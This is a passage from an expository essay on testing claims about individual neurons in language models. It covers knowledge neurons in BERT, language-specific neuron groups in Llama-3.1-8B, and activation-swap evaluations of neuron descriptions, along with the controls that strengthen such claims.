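Claims about facts are more ambitious. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) looked for neurons in BERT that express a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. The researchers worded each fact as several different prompts with the answer left blank, and scored the MLP neurons on each prompt with integrated gradients. For each prompt, they kept neurons with at least a fifth of the top score, and then kept only those that recurred across most of the prompts for that fact. This last step should remove neurons that respond to the wording.

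This left about four neurons per fact. Zeroing them reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues chose neurons by activation size instead, zeroing them reduced the probability by only 1.5%. The original neurons' average activation was 0.49 on web passages that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer, such as Ireland and Dublin, and close to zero on passages that mentioned only the subject.

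That is good evidence of contribution, at least for the group of four, but weaker evidence of specificity. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, or about 30% of each fact's neurons, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. Ablating the neurons for Dublin should therefore often disturb the model's knowledge of other capitals, and some of those neurons may have more to do with capitals in general than with Ireland.

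Dai and colleagues also tested whole relations. They took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the facts of one relation and set their output vectors to zero, which has the same effect as zeroing the neurons on every input.

| Relation removed | Rise in perplexity on it | Rise on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 106.6% | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 36.7% | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 128.2% | 4.3% |
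| Place of work | 141.2% | 10.1% |

The contrast is large, but the last column is an average. If it gives equal weight to the loss on each of the other 33 relations, a rise of 1.1% could come from a 43% rise on a single relation and none on the rest. Separate results for each relation would show whether it does.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, objected to the word "knowledge". They applied the same search to grammar, using sentences where BERT has to predict either a singular word ("this" or "that") or a plural one ("these" or "those"). The search found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones, about as consistently as it finds neurons for facts. Zeroing the plural neuron made BERT less likely to predict "these", as well as "both", "several" and other plural words not used in the search.

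It also made the model less likely to use "scattered", which usually comes before a plural noun but doesn't require one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues therefore think that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and that such neurons store patterns of word use instead of knowledge. The example is persuasive for this neuron. A researcher who had tested only words that must agree in number would have found a clean result and given the neuron a label that tied it too closely to grammar.

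Their other main objection is that the ablation rarely changes the answer. Zeroing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices. This matters to anyone who wants to edit a model, but it is weaker evidence about what the neurons do. If an answer has a probability of 0.60 and its nearest rival has 0.05, a 29% reduction leaves the answer at about 0.43, still far ahead, even though the neurons contributed substantially to its probability.

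Niu and colleagues suggest a useful further test in their work on editing model weights. They edited GPT-2 XL so that it gave Rome as the capital of Canada, but the edited model still continued the prompt "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". A researcher could also test an ablation in both directions. If four neurons hold the fact about Dublin, removing them should make the model worse at supplying both the city and the country. If the model gets worse at only one, the neurons are more likely to help produce a particular word.

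### Why a group result says little about its members

Many recent claims concern groups of hundreds of neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, from September 2026, is among the most careful. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares how a neuron's gate behaves in seven languages. If $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ describe how often the gate takes the value $v$ in two languages, their overlap is

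$$S = \int \min\big(p(v), q(v)\big)\,dv$$

The method assigns a neuron to French if its distribution on French overlaps little with its distribution on each of the other languages. An overlap of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap at all. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cut-off was 0.40.

The researchers tested each language's neurons as a group, replacing their gate values with the averages from the other languages. Across the seven languages, accuracy on reading questions fell by 4.94 percentage points in the target language and did not fall in the others. On school mathematics problems, available in five of the languages, it fell by 9.44 points in the target language and 0.18 in the others.

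Findings about a group of neurons don't carry over to its individual members. The French group has 780 neurons, and replacing their values lowered accuracy on 900 French reading questions by 5 points, or 45 questions. If every neuron contributed equally, each would account for about one seventeenth of a question. A group in which 80 neurons caused the entire drop and the other 700 contributed nothing would give the same result.

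Off-target effects can also cancel. Suppose ablating one neuron in the group raises the loss on computer code by 0.01 nats and ablating another lowers it by the same amount. Ablating both may leave the loss on code unchanged, so the group looks specific to French even though neither neuron is. Each neuron may also be a poor detector of its language. If the distributions of its gate value on two equally common languages overlap by 0.40, the best possible guess of the language from a single gate value is wrong 20% of the time.

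The choice of replacement value reveals another problem. The table shows the rise in loss on Wikipedia text in the target language for three of the groups in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Language | Neurons | Average gate value on it | Average on other languages | Rise in loss, set to zero | Rise in loss, set to other languages' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 188 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
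| French | 780 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 616 | 1.17 | −0.01 | 0.165 | 1.843 |

Setting the English group to zero does almost nothing, while replacing its activations with their average from other languages does 133 times as much damage. This is probably because these neurons are nearly inactive on English and more active on other languages, as the third and fourth columns show. Zeroing them on English text therefore changes little, while inserting the average from other languages switches them on. The damage seems to come from a false signal that the text isn't English, and many of these "English neurons" might be better described as neurons for text in other languages.

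A steering experiment is consistent with this reading. The researchers tried to switch the model from English to another language by changing the values of neurons for both languages. They succeeded about 75% of the time when they changed the English-group neurons with negative averages on English, and 15% of the time when they changed those with positive averages.

The French and Spanish rows are harder to explain. For a typical neuron in these groups, the average from other languages is close to zero, so the two replacements should be nearly the same. Yet one did four times as much damage as the other in French and eleven times as much in Spanish. A few unusual neurons that are quiet in the target language and active in others could account for much of the difference, but many tiny shifts could also add up. Telling these explanations apart would require results for individual neurons.

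To make a claim about one neuron in a group, a researcher should ablate it alone, and also ablate the rest of the group with that neuron left intact. For the French group, this would take 1,560 extra conditions, which is a lot, but it would show which neurons matter and which were merely selected along with them.

### Testing a description by swapping activations

A description of a neuron is easier to test if it makes predictions about both the neuron's activations and the model's behaviour. Huang, Geiger and colleagues proposed a way to test both kinds of prediction in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, and applied it to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL.

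The observational part is to check whether the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% with the best-scoring descriptions. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fitted the description, and only 50% of the examples that activated them fitted it. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

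The original scores did not reflect these errors because they came from only ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to the years 2000 and 2001, but the neuron responds only to 2000. The mistake lowers the score only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If 0.1% of texts contain it, the chance of that is about 0.5%, so this half-wrong description will nearly always get a perfect score.

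The second part of the test is an intervention. For a neuron $a$ that supposedly represents years, the researcher needs a task that depends on the year, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". Call this prompt $b$, and call the same prompt with 2000 instead of 2023 $s$. The researcher runs the model on $b$ but gives the neuron the activation $a(s)$ that it has on $s$. If $M$ is the model's answer, the description passes when

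$$M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b) = M(s)$$

The model should now answer 2001. Any other answer, including the original 2024, counts as a failure. This test is much stricter than an ablation, where any loss of performance can look like support for the claim, because a general disruption is unlikely to produce exactly 2001.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way. When they also swapped groups of neurons, on most tasks those chosen by GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as random ones, while those chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words did much better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect.

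The pass mark may be too strict for a single neuron. A neuron that moved the model's output a tenth of the way towards 2001 would fail, despite making a real contribution. Reporting how far the swap moves the logits would be better.

In this test, observation can reveal that a neuron also responds to other things, and the swap can reveal that the model doesn't use the neuron as described. A neuron that responds to both years and poetry could pass the swap perfectly, because none of the prompts contains poetry.

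### Tests that strengthen a claim

Recording a neuron's activations over a wide corpus is the most direct way to look for other features it responds to. In 300 million tokens, Gurnee and colleagues found many unrelated phrases that activate their "prime factors" neuron, but they had to search 10 billion to see that German words dominate its strongest activations.

The size of the corpus puts a limit on what such a search can miss. If a feature occurs at a fraction $f$ of tokens, independently of the rest, the chance of meeting it at least once in $N$ tokens is

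$$1 - (1 - f)^N \approx 1 - e^{-fN}$$

This reaches 95% when $N$ is about $3/f$, so a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens requires a corpus of about 30 million. Even if the feature occurs in the corpus, the researcher may not notice it. In 300 million tokens, it would occur about 30 times, but if 2% of the corpus is French, a French neuron could also respond to some six million French tokens. Removing the French text makes the feature much easier to notice. The neuron may still respond to features that are even rarer or absent from the corpus.

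Measuring off-target effects across many contexts tests whether the other activations matter. The study of language neurons shows why these contexts must include ones closely related to the target. It found 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese, and replacing their values raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. If the study had compared Chinese only with European languages, these neurons would have looked specific to Chinese. A small off-target effect is also weak evidence of specificity unless the on-target effect is large. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compares several ways of finding knowledge neurons in models that handle images as well as text. Suppressing the neurons found by one method did the least harm to other knowledge but also had less effect on the target. Even a large set of contexts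 can't reveal harm to a feature that is absent or very rare in all of them.

Comparing selected neurons with matched random ones helps researchers avoid mistaking ordinary damage for a special role. The language study has an unusually good version of this control, which pairs each selected neuron with a random one from the same layer and moves both gate values by the same number of standard deviations. For French, changing the random neurons raised the loss by 0.021, compared with 1.208 for the selected group. Across all seven languages, changing the random neurons harmed other languages as much as the target language. The damage therefore depended on which neurons the researchers changed, not only on how far they moved them. But this control can't show that a neuron has only one important role, because changing a neuron with two would also do more damage than changing a random one.

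Testing a second replacement value can change the interpretation completely, as it did for the English group. If replacing the neuron's activation with zero and with an average from other text gives similar results, the researcher can be more confident that the damage comes from losing the neuron's signal. If the results differ, it helps to check which value is closer to the neuron's normal activation on the text. Similar results give no evidence about a feature missing from the test set, since both measurements use the same texts.

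The output vector gives evidence that doesn't depend on any choice of text. Gurnee and colleagues examined neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence and multiplied their output vectors by the weights that produce the logits. The neurons promote most tokens that begin with a capital letter, especially words like "However" and "Finally", and suppress most lower-case ones. Among the lower-case tokens they promote most are "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that they also help predict web addresses, where a full stop is followed by a lower-case name. Someone who read only the strongest activating texts could easily miss this. But the calculation covers only a neuron's direct effect on the logits. It would show that the German neuron promotes German tokens, but not that later neurons depend on it to recognise German phrases. It also doesn't show which inputs activate the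 neuron, so a rare feature that uses the same output would go unnoticed.

Finally, a researcher can repeat the work in another model. Lakretz and colleagues found number units in retrained copies of their network, and the language study found similar groups in several other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. This makes it unlikely that the main finding is a quirk of one training run. Replication is much weaker evidence about an individual neuron's rare features. If unrelated features share neurons by accident, the combinations will differ between models, so a French neuron with no detectable second role in one model may have a counterpart in another that also responds to chemical formulas.
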